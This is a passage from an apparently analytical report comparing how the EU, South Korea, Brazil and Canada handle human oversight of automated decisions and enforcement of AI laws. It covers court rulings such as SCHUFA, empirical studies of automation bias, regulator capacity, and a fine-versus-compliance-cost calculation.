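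Article 14 obliges the provider to make sure the person overseeing the system can understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. That person must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and to stop the system with a button or a similar procedure. The article does not set how often anyone must do any of this, or how many applications one person may oversee.

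People tend to accept what a computer suggests, which psychologists call automation bias. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware" of this tendency. That is a modest aim, because people can know about a bias and still act on it. The article does not require the provider to measure how often overseers accept a wrong recommendation, which would be the obvious way to check whether the oversight works.

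Article 26 separately requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. An inspector can check training records fairly easily, but authority is harder to verify, since a recruiter who has to justify every departure from the ranking to a manager may have formal authority but little in practice.

The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Under the recital explaining this rule, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, both people may work for the same organisation and one may be the system's operator. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This is a large exception,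 because police forces and border agencies are among the most likely users of the technology.

Much of the detail on Article 14's oversight duty is still missing. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published a *Human oversight guideline* that goes through the article paragraph by paragraph, but the European standards bodies have not finished their standard on oversight. No European employer has to comply until December 2027, so there is not yet any established European practice under Article 14 for other countries to copy.

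### How European courts treat a token human

European courts have more experience with Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

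A lender might try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee confirm every automated refusal and arguing that a human had decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this much harder on 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the score, and the agency outlined how its scoring worked but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

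The referring German court reported that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant had a poor score. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, Article 22 would cover neither the agency, which did not grant loans, nor the lender, whose employee had formally made the decision. The applicant also could not get a proper explanation from the lender, which did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

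The ruling leaves open how heavily a lender must rely on a score for it to apply. National courts have to decide this from what lenders do in practice. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already looked at what a company did in practice in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic.

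None of this is apparent from the wording of Article 22. The text describes a right, but the Court of Justice treated it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. This is consistent with Legrand's argument, since judges in another country that copies the word "solely" could reasonably read it literally.

Human involvement also has different effects under the two European laws. If a recruiter genuinely makes the decision, Article 22 of the GDPR may no longer apply, but the ranking software remains high-risk under the AI Act, and its provider and deployer keep their duties.

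### South Korea: oversight as a way out

Article 34 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires a business that provides high-impact AI to arrange "human management and oversight". The statute has no equivalent of the list in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which sets out what the overseer must be able to do. FPF notes that a national committee can add to the duties in Article 34, and the science ministry has issued a guideline explaining them. Under the guideline, businesses should set standards for human involvement and decide how it will work while they develop a system, then inspect the system regularly and train people once it is running. The business must also publish contact details for whoever manages and supervises the system, according to a column by the lawyer Lee Geun-woo.

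Park objects that the guideline lists the same broad procedures for every kind of system. In his view, a person should take part in each decision when AI affects someone's rights, as in hiring. A power station needs someone who can watch the system and step in during an emergency. The developer is better placed to arrange the emergency controls, but only the employer can put a competent recruiter in charge of a hiring decision.

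In hiring, the Korean ministry has assigned the oversight duty to the wrong company. Park describes a developer that makes hiring software, a start-up that resells it, an employer that uses it and a person who applies for a job. European law imposes duties on the developer and the employer to protect the applicant. Under the ministry's interpretation of Korean law, the developer and the reseller have the duties, and the employer is a "user" whom they must protect. The applicant is an "affected person", whom the law mentions only in connection with impact assessments, and companies need only make an effort to carry those out.

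A Korean employer therefore has no duty under the act to give the recruiter training, time or authority. The developer can write instructions about all three but cannot make the employer follow them, except perhaps through a contract. A lender that builds its own software may also escape duties under the act. According to ZDNet Korea, the lawyer Kang Ji-won told the Seoul seminar that such a lender could claim to provide loans rather than AI. The lender might then conclude that it need not tell applicants about the AI, and applicants who don't know about it are unlikely to ask for a human to review their case.

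The Korean ministry's guideline on which systems are high-impact weakens the oversight duty further. It largely leaves out systems in which a person takes part in the decision, so human involvement can remove the duty altogether. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that when the act took effect, officials described high-impact AI as fully automated systems and said that no service in the country qualified, which meant the duty applied to no domestic service.

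The ministry's approach is defensible. If companies face extra duties only when they remove people from decisions, they have an incentive to keep people involved, which a regulator may care about more than paperwork. But the incentive works only if the ministry distinguishes real involvement from merely signing off on decisions. Until the ministry or a court rules on such a case, companies have to guess how much involvement is enough.

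South Korea's right to challenge automated decisions comes from its privacy law. Since 15 March 2024, Article 37-2 has let people refuse a decision or demand an explanation if a fully automated system made it and it significantly affects their rights or obligations, as the law firm Hwawoo's *개인정보위, 「자동화된 결정에 대한 조치기준」 행정예고* (2024) explains. People cannot refuse when the company relies on consent, a contract or a specific law, which covers many loan and job decisions, but they can still ask for an explanation or a review. When they can refuse, they may have a human redo the decision.

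The privacy commission later issued a notice with criteria for which decisions count as automated and when their effect is significant, according to Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*. In an example the commission has used, an AI interview that rejects a job applicant on its own counts as an automated decision, but a decision by a hiring committee that has real authority and consults the AI's results does not.

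The Korean provision resembles Article 22, but the National Assembly passed it in February 2023, more than nine months before the SCHUFA ruling. Korean judges could adopt the European court's reasoning and find that a company which almost always follows a score has automated its decision. The provision's words "completely automated" make that harder, and European rulings do not bind Korean courts. For now, a Korean employer can avoid both the right to refuse in privacy law and the high-impact class in the AI law by giving a recruiter a real say in the decision. In effect, the science ministry has brought into the AI law a test that Europe uses only for data protection.

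The privacy right excludes fully automated decisions that public bodies make under South Korea's general law on public administration. In October 2026, the government produced an ethics standard for officials who use AI to select welfare recipients or decide on permits. According to Edaily's *AI가 결정했으니 끝?* (2026), people must keep final responsibility and control, and agencies need procedures for staff to intervene and for compensating errors. This standard is closer to Article 14 than the high-impact guideline is, but welfare applicants usually cannot enforce an ethics standard as European applicants can enforce Article 22.

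The timing of human involvement matters more with AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. At the same seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly's research service pointed out that a check after an agent has finished may come too late to prevent harm. But requiring approval at every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Jeong suggested deciding in advance which actions need a person's confirmation. Article 14 leaves that choice mainly to the provider, and the Korean duty leaves it to the businesses that supply the system.

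### Brazil: the right to a review without a reviewer

Brazil had a right to human review before it had an AI bill. Article 20 of its general data protection law, passed in August 2018, let people ask for a review "by a natural person" of decisions that software alone had made about them, including decisions based on credit and consumer profiles. In December 2018, before the law came into force, President Michel Temer deleted the words "by a natural person" through a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect immediately but needs congressional approval.

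Congress tried to restore the requirement for a human reviewer when it converted the decree into a permanent law in 2019. Its version would have let the data protection authority adjust the requirement to the size of the company and the volume of data. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph, arguing that it would make many start-ups' business plans unworkable and reduce the supply of credit. Congress did not override the veto. Brazilians can still ask for a review, but the law no longer requires a person to carry it out, so a company can argue that running the application through another program is enough.

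This change was easy to miss in a comparison with the GDPR. Both laws let people challenge decisions made by software alone, and the Brazilian law looks broader because it covers any such decision that affects a person's interests. But only the GDPR guarantees human review. Brazil adopted the right to challenge and then removed the human review requirement, which would have cost companies the most, more because of credit markets than legal culture.

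Brazil's PL 2338 would restore human review for high-risk systems. The first version, in 2023, closely copied Article 14 of the EU AI Act. It required that overseers be able to understand the system, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its results, override them and interrupt the system. It also gave people a right to human review unless the company could prove that review was impossible and offered an effective alternative. The text the Senate passed in 2024 keeps oversight and review, but the right to review depends on the context, the risk and the state of technology.

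The Brazilian bill goes further than the AI Act in one respect by putting human review in the same law as the risk tiers and letting people contest a system's predictions as well as its decisions. A Brazilian court would not need a ruling like SCHUFA to reach a credit score that a bank treats as final. But the right to review may not cover that score, because the Senate's list of high-risk uses no longer names credit scoring. A bank could argue that the old Article 20 still applies and that no person has to review its refusals. The presidential veto had specifically protected credit decisions, and the AI bill may leave much of that protection in place.

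The Chamber has not voted on PL 2338. A Chamber committee approved a separate bill on AI and consumers in June 2026. Until Congress passes one of these bills, Brazil has no general duty of human oversight and no guarantee of review by a human. Some sectors have their own oversight rules. For example, the medical council requires physicians to keep control of diagnosis.

### Canada: oversight in a few words

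AIDA as introduced in June 2022 did not list human oversight among its main duties. The government's companion paper added oversight as a principle, under which developers would have to design high-impact systems so that the people running them could exercise "meaningful oversight". The November 2023 amendments would have put oversight into the bill itself, but only briefly, leaving much of the detail to regulations.

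Canada's privacy bill, part of the same package, would have given people an explanation of automated decisions that could significantly affect them, but no right to a human reviewer. Its definition of an automated decision system was broader than Europe's because it included technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement. A lender could not have escaped the duty to explain by having an employee approve each decision. This was a simple way to close the gap that the Court of Justice dealt with in SCHUFA, but the bill lapsed with AIDA.

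Canada has stronger rules in areas that AIDA would not have covered. Under a 2019 federal directive, a person must make the final decision when a government system falls in one of the two highest impact levels. Since September 2023, Québec has required businesses to tell people when software alone has made a decision about them, and to let them put their case to an employee who can review it. Neither rule depends on a European-style list of high-risk systems.

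| Law | Oversight while the system is in use | Human review after a decision | Effect of involving a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act and GDPR | Provider and deployer; Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do | Yes, for some automated decisions under the GDPR | System stays high-risk; Article 22 may not apply if the involvement is real |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act and privacy law | Businesses that supply high-impact AI; usually not the employer using it | Limited right to refuse completely automated decisions | Can take a system out of both laws |
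| Brazil: data protection law | No general duty | Review, but not necessarily by a person | Article 20 may not apply |
| Brazil: PL 2338 | Duty for high-risk systems | Yes, depending on context, risk and technology | High-risk unless an exemption applies |
| Canada: AIDA and privacy bill (lapsed) | Brief duty in the 2023 amendments | None; explanation only | Duty to explain would still apply |

### Whether oversight works anywhere

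All these laws rest on the assumption that a person who can overrule a system will do so when it is wrong. The legal scholar Ben Green questioned this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies on how public bodies use algorithms. Some banned fully automated decisions, while others required officials to keep their discretion or be meaningfully involved. Green found little evidence that people could do what these policies required of them. He also argued that the policies made matters worse by giving agencies a reason to adopt flawed systems and letting them blame the officials using them when something went wrong.

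Green was writing before ChatGPT and the final AI Act, and much of his evidence came from tools such as risk scores in criminal courts. The European Commission's research centre has since run a larger test on lending and hiring, the kinds of decisions that the AI Act covers. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany made these decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated, and others from one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

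The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit behind the study, reports that the fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, because participants still brought their own biases to the decisions. Gaudeul and colleagues found in interviews that participants put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

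The experiment is good evidence of how ordinary professionals respond when an employer gives them a recommendation. It is weaker evidence of how oversight would work if Article 14 were implemented well, because the participants judged scenarios rather than real applicants and did not work under a full compliance programme. Training and better guidance might improve the results. A country copying the rule should still place the burden of proof on those who expect oversight to work, since the participants already had the professional experience a regulator would look for.

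An American experiment on hiring found a similar effect. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with AI that showed no racial preference, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 percent of the time. The AI introduced a bias that participants had not shown on their own, and human oversight did not keep it out of the final choices.

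Oversight seems to work better when the person has information the system lacks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly in tasks that required choosing between options, as recruiters and loan officers do. When people outperformed the AI on their own, combining the two tended to help. As AI systems improve, fewer overseers will outperform them on routine cases, though a loan officer may still know that a borrower's drop in income was temporary.

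Human oversight could also make people more willing to accept bad decisions. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at a large European savings bank, which compared investment advice from AI alone with advice on which a human banker had the final say. The banker's involvement did not reduce the quality of the advice, and customers were more willing to follow it, which left them better off. They followed it because the banker's presence made it more appealing, not because they thought human and AI together gave better advice. This helped investors who would otherwise have ignored good recommendations, but the same effect could make a bad decision easier for a rejected loan applicant to accept.

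Competence may also fade once people rely on AI. In a 2025 study of four Polish endoscopy centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28 percent of colonoscopies before the centres began using AI for other patients, and in 22 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, but it raises a problem for Article 26. A person who is competent when a deployer assigns them may be less competent a year later.

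Human oversight is still useful despite these results, because a person can stop a system that rejects every applicant or crashes halfway through a procedure. But a person who looks at one application at a time can hardly notice that the software puts older applicants at a small disadvantage, because the pattern appears only across hundreds of decisions. Korea's guideline on regular inspections could help detect this better than a recruiter's approval, if inspectors compare results between groups. However, the hiring systems that most need such inspections are largely outside the Korean class.

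Oversight may also serve accountability even if it does not improve decisions. *Better together* (Corrêa, 2025) distinguishes the claim that people can correct bias and error from the claim that assigning oversight to named people makes someone answerable. The experiments mainly test the first claim. The second is plausible if the named person had the time and power to act differently. Otherwise, as Green warned, the most junior person takes the blame for a system that someone else chose.

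A country that copied Article 14 word for word would therefore have a weak duty, so it is hard to criticise Brazil or South Korea simply for departing from the European text. The more serious objection to the Korean approach is that a company that involves a person avoids both the oversight duty and the act's requirements to manage risks, explain results and document safety measures for high-impact AI. In the European experiment, making the system fairer did more to reduce discrimination than having a professional oversee it. The Korean ministry lets the involvement of a human decision-maker take a system out of the high-impact class, and so gives up duties that could improve the software in return for a safeguard that often fails.

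## Who enforces the borrowed rules, and with what means

Under the Korean guideline, hiring software can be exempt from the high-impact duties if a recruiter makes the final choice. To verify this, an official has to ask for records, question staff and compare the software's rankings with the final decisions. Most duties in the borrowed laws require similar checks. To carry them out, an authority needs legal powers, trained staff, money and enough independence to challenge companies that its own government wants to see grow.

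National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office share enforcement of the EU AI Act, although some governments set up their authorities late. Under the Act's *Chapter XII*, a company that uses a banned system faces a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. The limit is 15 million euros or 3 percent for breaking most other duties, including those on high-risk systems, and 7.5 million euros or 1 percent for giving an authority misleading information. The higher of the two figures applies, except for small and medium-sized companies, which face the lower one.

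### South Korea: one ministry for promotion and enforcement

The Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) is in charge of Korea's AI Basic Act, according to the act's official English listing. It also runs the act's industry support programmes, so it both funds Korean AI companies and decides whether to investigate them.

The ministry's powers are weaker than they first appear. It can investigate a company, order it to correct a breach and, according to Cooley, suspend a service that threatens safety. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about 21,000 dollars. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the ministry can impose that fine immediately for only two kinds of breach: failing to tell users in advance that a service runs on high-impact or generative AI, and, for a large foreign company, failing to appoint a representative in Korea.

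The ministry can fine a company for breaching the duties specific to high-impact AI only if the company disobeys a corrective order. These duties range from the initial check of whether a system is high-impact to keeping safety records for five years. The same rule applies to the duty to label AI-generated content. Cooley also lists refusing a government inspection as a breach that can lead to a fine, but Shin & Kim do not.

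Suppose a company sells fully automated hiring software and never writes a risk management plan. After a complaint, the ministry investigates and orders the company to write one. If the company complies, it pays nothing, however many applicants the software has already rejected. A company that expects this has little financial reason to write the plan before the order arrives.

The ministry was unlikely to issue even a corrective order in 2026. When the act took effect on 22 January, the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year, which according to Shin & Kim covers investigations and corrective orders as well as fines. The ministry would investigate only in very exceptional cases, such as a death, a human rights violation or another serious social problem. A biased hiring tool could arguably count as a human rights violation, but applicants would first have to discover the bias,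 and the ministry would have to agree that the case was exceptional.

The grace period could end in January 2027. On 8 December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, the main employers' group, said it had asked the government to extend it, according to the Electronic Times. The request was one of 169 deregulation proposals that the federation sent to a presidential committee, the finance ministry and the office that coordinates government policy. The government had not announced a decision.

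The federation argued that fines should wait until the rules were clear. It said the standards for telling users about AI were still vague and the ministry had not finished its detailed notice on the duties for high-impact AI. A developer quoted in its report feared that companies would build systems to fit the provisional criteria and then have to rebuild them. Smaller companies had made even less progress. In a survey presented at the National Assembly in January, only 2 percent of 101 start-ups said they had a compliance plan and were preparing. The survey came at the start of the grace period, so it can't show whether the year without fines helped.

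The federation has a point about fairness, since a company can hardly follow a standard that nobody has written. But the ministry is responsible for the unfinished standards, so if they justify postponing fines, it can put off enforcement for as long as it likes by not finishing them. The Korean ministry needed only to announce a policy to postpone fines. Europe also postponed its high-risk rules because standards were missing, but the Commission had to persuade the Parliament and the Council to amend the law, in a public vote and with new fixed dates.

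The ministry's planned 2027 budget shows its priorities, though less precisely than critics suggest. In *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, 박 (2026) reports figures obtained by Lee Ju-hee, a member of the National Assembly. Of 9.43 trillion won, 6.149 trillion would go to AI models, computing power and data, and 27.4 billion to AI safety and trust. The first amount is 224 times the second, up from 36 times in 2024. One project to buy servers with graphics processors would cost about 140 times the whole safety budget.

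Computing hardware costs much more than inspectors, so even a country that enforces its law well would normally spend far more on hardware than on enforcement. The safety budget, which rose by 36 percent, pays for testing, attempts to find weaknesses in AI systems, work on deepfakes, and ethics assessments, not for investigating companies. The figures are better evidence that promotion dominates the ministry's work than that the ministry could not afford to enforce the act.

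For now the ministry mainly gives advice. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, an American government guide for exporters, notes that the ministry runs its help desk through the Korea Software Industry Association. A company may be more willing to admit a problem to a trade association than to an inspector. But the association represents the companies it advises, and people harmed by an AI system need an impartial office.

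### Whether the Korean law was built not to bite

The privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min thinks the weakness is deliberate. His *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* identifies two strategies in the draft decree that the ministry published in September 2025, one to delay the act's consequences and one to narrow its reach. The best evidence for the first is the ministry's description of the grace period as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The government also renamed the National AI Committee the National AI Strategy Committee, which Min reads as a shift from oversight to growth.

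The ministry could have used the decree to extend the act's reach by adding areas to the list of high-impact uses, but chose not to. It set the computing threshold for the most powerful systems so high that very few models will meet it. It also treated a company that offers another firm's AI as having met its high-impact duties if the original developer has met them. Foreign companies need a Korean representative only if they have a trillion won in annual revenue, ten billion won in revenue from AI services or a million daily users in Korea. Min concludes that the act is "largely an empty shell" and that only privacy law can hold AI companies to account.

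Two months later the Ministry of Science and ICT published a revised draft and its own case for it. The *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an approach that favours promotion over regulation and imposes only the minimum necessary rules. The ministry said it exempted products under sectoral laws to avoid duplicate rules. It promised to decide within 30 days, or 60 at most, whether a system is high-impact. It also planned to help companies pay for testing, certification and impact assessments, and said the year without fines would give them time to prepare.

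The ministry and Min agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether a law that requires little at first will require more later. The ministry's approach makes sense if companies break the rules mainly because they don't understand them, and the number of enquiries to the help desk suggests that many don't. It makes less sense for a company that understands the rules but would rather not spend the money to comply, because advice won't change that company's mind and the ministry has almost no fines it can impose.

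Min's points about the grace period and the list of areas are weaker than the others. A grace period can end, and Europe's high-risk rules will start even later than January 2027. The ministry can also add areas to the list by decree at any time. But the fine ceiling and the rule that most breaches lead first to an order are in the statute, so only the National Assembly can change them. Even a ministry determined to enforce the law could impose a fine of no more than 30 million won.

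Other critics think the act is too burdensome. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, objects to broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers" that could misdirect oversight and hold back innovation. Both complaints can be true. Without inspections, careless companies would ignore the act and pay nothing, so most of the compliance costs would fall on careful companies, which least need regulating but would still hire lawyers, write plans and label their products.

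Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, has praised Korea's approach, saying that a first year of guidance instead of punishment could be an example for other countries (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). AWS sells computing services to many of the firms that the act regulates, so it has an interest in gentle enforcement. The idea is still reasonable if the guidance year ends. Governments considering this model should wait to see what the Korean ministry does when a company ignores its first order.

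### Brazil: a regulator that senators could not appoint

Under PL 2338, the data protection authority (ANPD) would coordinate a system of AI regulators (SIA). Bodies such as the health and telecommunications agencies would supervise AI in their own fields. The Senate's text would let regulators fine companies or suspend an AI system, powers similar to those the ANPD already has under data protection law.

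Under Brazil's constitution, only the president may propose a law that creates public bodies or gives them new administrative duties, but PL 2338 began in the Senate. *Brazil's AI Act*, by the law firm Barbieri Advogados, explains that the bill may therefore have a *vício de iniciativa*, a defect in who proposed it. The Supreme Court has held that a president cannot cure such a defect by signing the law. A company fined by the ANPD could thus have argued that the authority never validly received its power over AI.

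The government's complementary bill of December 2025 would prevent this, because the executive itself proposes the SIA and the ANPD's role as coordinator in that bill. The Chamber of Deputies has to combine it with PL 2338 before or during the vote. The government's bill would achieve little alone, because the duties its regulators would enforce do not yet exist. Both bills were still pending in December 2026.

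Brazil had met the same problem with data protection. In August 2018 President Michel Temer signed the data protection law but vetoed the part that created the enforcement authority, the ANPD, because Congress had proposed it. He created the authority that December in the same provisional measure that removed the right to a human reviewer. Kahn-Freund expected rules about public institutions to be among the hardest to transplant. The obstacle here was a rule about who may propose a new authority, which comparing the bill's duties with those in the AI Act would not reveal.

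The ANPD has become more independent since then. It started inside the president's office and became a separate public body in 2022. In September 2025, another provisional measure made it a regulatory agency and provided for 200 specialist posts. Until then it had relied largely on officials borrowed from elsewhere in government. The new staff will have other work besides AI, because Congress has also made the ANPD responsible for a law protecting children online.

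While it waits, the ANPD is running a small regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products under its supervision. According to TozziniFreire, the first cycle began in March 2026 and has three participants. One makes software to secure AI agents, another manages railway traffic in real time, and the third offers medical AI. The ANPD's first report, in July, found that the companies and the University of São Paulo's AI centre needed to communicate better. The sandbox gives officials useful experience of real systems, but it will teach them little about companies that don't want to work with the regulator, because all three participants volunteered.

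### Canada: a commissioner inside the industry department

AIDA would have given most enforcement powers to Canada's industry minister, who also promoted the country's AI sector. The minister could have demanded records, ordered an audit and stopped the use of a system that created a serious risk of imminent harm. To help with this work, the minister would have appointed a senior official of the department as AI and Data Commissioner and could have delegated powers to them. The commissioner would therefore have depended on the minister for the authority to act against a favoured company.

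One of critics' main objections to Canada's bill was that the commissioner depended on the minister. In its November 2023 amendments, the government proposed to give the commissioner some powers directly, but it kept the post inside the minister's department. Drafters in both Canada and South Korea put enforcement where the government already had its AI specialists. That saves money and avoids competition for scarce experts, but it also makes one minister responsible for both the industry's growth and how strictly officials police it.

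The EU's arrangement is partly similar. The Commission promotes European AI while its AI Office supervises some providers, and member states can choose an authority with close ties to an economics ministry. But the AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, and a company's competitors or critics can cite that requirement in court.

AIDA was much tougher on paper than the Korean act. A court could have fined a company up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever was higher, for breaking the main duties on high-impact systems, and up to 25 million dollars or 5 percent for the most serious offences. But the government wrote in its companion paper that it would concentrate on education, guidelines and voluntary compliance in the first years, so Canada too planned to enforce lightly at first. Prosecutors would also have had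 to prove an offence in court, which usually takes longer than imposing an administrative fine.

The government has since proposed a new regulator to oversee both online safety and privacy. Global News' *How the federal government’s proposed digital regulator would work*, from July 2026, describes the body as powerful and reports that some experts welcomed the plan while others worried about it. The regulator could fill a gap, because the federal privacy commissioner can investigate companies and publish findings but cannot fine them under the current private-sector law. When the commissioner's office found in 2021 that Clearview AI had unlawfully collected Canadians' photographs for facial recognition, it could only recommend changes.

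Bill C-34 does not cover hiring software, so a company whose hiring tool discriminates would answer mainly to human rights bodies and, if it misused personal data, to the privacy regulator.

### What data protection shows about capacity

South Korea and Brazil both aligned their data protection laws with Europe's before they turned to AI. Their privacy regulators have very different records, which offer some evidence of how well each can enforce borrowed rules.

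The Personal Information Protection Commission (2023), not the science ministry, is responsible for South Korea's privacy act. In August 2025 the commission fined SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, about 134.8 billion won after hackers stole data on some 23 million subscribers. The fine was the commission's largest up to then and about 4,500 times the maximum fine for one breach of the AI Basic Act. In January 2026 SK Telecom sued to annul it.

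The commission has also acted against AI companies. In 2021 it ordered Scatter Lab, a start-up that had trained a chatbot on people's private messages without proper consent, to pay 103.3 million won in penalties. That was more than three times the AI act's maximum, even though the company was small.

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, imposed its first fine in July 2023, almost five years after the data protection law passed. Telekall, a very small telemarketing firm accused of offering lists of WhatsApp contacts for election campaigns, had to pay 14,400 reais (less than 3,000 euros). The amount was low because the law limits each fine to 2 percent of a company's Brazilian revenue. Most of the authority's next sanctions went to public bodies, which it can warn but not fine.

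The ANPD's fines understate its effect, though. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI or pay 50,000 reais for each day it failed to comply. It lifted the ban only after Meta agreed to inform people clearly and make it easier for them to object. In January 2025 it told the company behind the World project to stop paying Brazilians for iris scans. These orders affected far more people than the Telekall fine did, and they show that a young authority with few staff can deal with a large company when it chooses a clear case and has the power to stop the practice.

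The law firm Barbieri Advogados expects that Brazil would not seriously enforce an AI law until 2030 or later, even if Congress had passed it in 2026, based on how long data protection took. Congress did not pass the bill that year, which pushes the date back. But the firm probably overestimates the time needed after passage, because Brazil had to create its data protection agency, the ANPD, from nothing and would now be giving new work to an existing agency.

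Staff numbers explain less of the difference than one might expect. The Korean commission had 154 posts when it became a full government agency in August 2020. The ANPD's 200 new specialist posts would, once filled, make it at least as large, though it covers four times as many people. The Korean commission had more experience and an older law, and it could base fines on the turnover of very large Korean companies.

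European law also gave governments that wanted trade benefits a reason to build a proper privacy regulator. Companies can send personal data freely from the EU to a foreign country only if the European Commission decides that the country protects the data adequately, which includes having an independent regulator. South Korea's talks with the Commission had stalled partly because its old regulator lacked independence and powers. The Commission approved South Korea in December 2021, after the 2020 reform, and Brazil in January 2026. The AI Act offers no comparable reward for building a proper AI regulator.

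The weakness of Korea's AI act is hard to blame on a general lack of capacity. The state has officials who can investigate a large technology company and defend a heavy fine, but the National Assembly gave the AI act to a different body, which can impose only a *gwataeryo*, an administrative fine with a fixed ceiling. Korean law also has the *gwajinggeum*, a penalty that can be tied to a company's turnover. The privacy commission imposed both on SK Telecom, and the *gwataeryo* came to only 9.6 million won.

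The science ministry also investigated the SK Telecom breach, under a separate law on information networks, and announced a fine of up to 30 million won because the company had reported the attack late. The privacy commission's fine was thousands of times larger because the ministry was applying a law with a lower ceiling, not because its investigators were less capable. If the Assembly moved the AI act to the commission without changing the penalties, the commission might open more cases, but its fines under the act would be just as small.

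Min is therefore right that privacy law has the stronger penalties, but privacy law cannot replace the AI act. It applies only where a company processes personal data, which leaves out software that controls a power station or a water supply. It also imposes no general duty to test a hiring tool for bias before selling it. SK Telecom was penalized for failing to protect its customers' data, but a lender could protect its data perfectly and still use an unfair credit score.

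### When a fine is large enough

A simple calculation shows how much the ceilings matter. Suppose a company cares only about money. Complying costs it C a year, and if it doesn't comply it faces a fine of F with a probability of p. It will comply when

p × F > C

or, put another way, when the chance of a fine is greater than C divided by F. If compliance costs 10,000 euros and the fine is 100,000, the company complies only if it thinks the chance of a fine is above 10 percent.

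The most widely quoted figure for C is 29,300 euros a year for each high-risk system. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) cites an American opinion article, which took the figure from a website called SQ Magazine. It almost certainly comes from a 2021 study by Andrea Renda and colleagues for the European Commission, which estimated 29,277 euros. Accuracy and robustness accounted for 10,733 euros of that and human oversight for 7,764. The rest covered training data, documentation and information for users.

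The 29,300-euro estimate is old and rough. The researchers made it before the AI Act took its final form, and they assumed a system that cost 170,000 euros to develop. They counted the quality management system separately, at 193,000 to 330,000 euros for a company setting one up from nothing. The figure is still plausible, because according to 송, the Commission estimated in April 2026 that some high-risk systems already covered by product-safety rules would cost an extra 23,850 to 40,400 euros.

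The table uses it for every country, together with the largest fine for breaking the duties on high-risk or high-impact systems. Amounts for Brazil and Canada are converted at six reais and 1.6 Canadian dollars to the euro.

| Law and company | Largest fine | Chance of a fine needed to make compliance pay |
|---|---|---|
| EU: large company | 15 million euros, or 3% of turnover if higher | 0.2% or less |
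| EU: small company, turnover of 2 million euros | 60,000 euros | 49% |
| EU: small company, turnover of 500,000 euros | 15,000 euros | Impossible |
| Brazil (bill): revenue of 2.5 billion reais or more | 50 million reais | 0.35% |
| Brazil (bill): revenue of 20 million reais | 400,000 reais | 44% |
| Canada (lapsed bill): any company | 10 million Canadian dollars, or 3% of revenue if higher | 0.5% or less |
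| South Korea: any company | 30 million won, about 20,000 euros, after disobeying an order | Impossible |

Korea's maximum fine is about two thirds of the assumed cost of compliance, so a company that considered only fines would not comply even if it were certain to be caught. This remains true with the lowest of the Commission's recent cost estimates, 23,850 euros. A company can also avoid the fine by obeying the first order, so its expected fine for not complying before then is zero.

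Europe's maximum fine for a large company is high enough that even rare enforcement could make compliance worthwhile. If authorities fined two in every thousand large offenders a year, and imposed the maximum, complying would cost less than the expected fine. But real fines are usually well below the maximum. If the typical fine were a tenth of it, authorities would have to fine about two in every hundred large offenders a year, which is considerable work for bodies that have barely started.

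The maximum European fines are much lower for small companies than the headline figures. Because a small company faces the lower of the two limits, one with a turnover below about 977,000 euros cannot be fined as much as the assumed cost of compliance. Many start-ups that sell a single hiring tool will fall below that threshold. Legislators had good reasons to spare them, since a fine of 15 million euros would destroy almost any start-up, but fines give the smallest European providers no more reason to comply than they give Korean providers.

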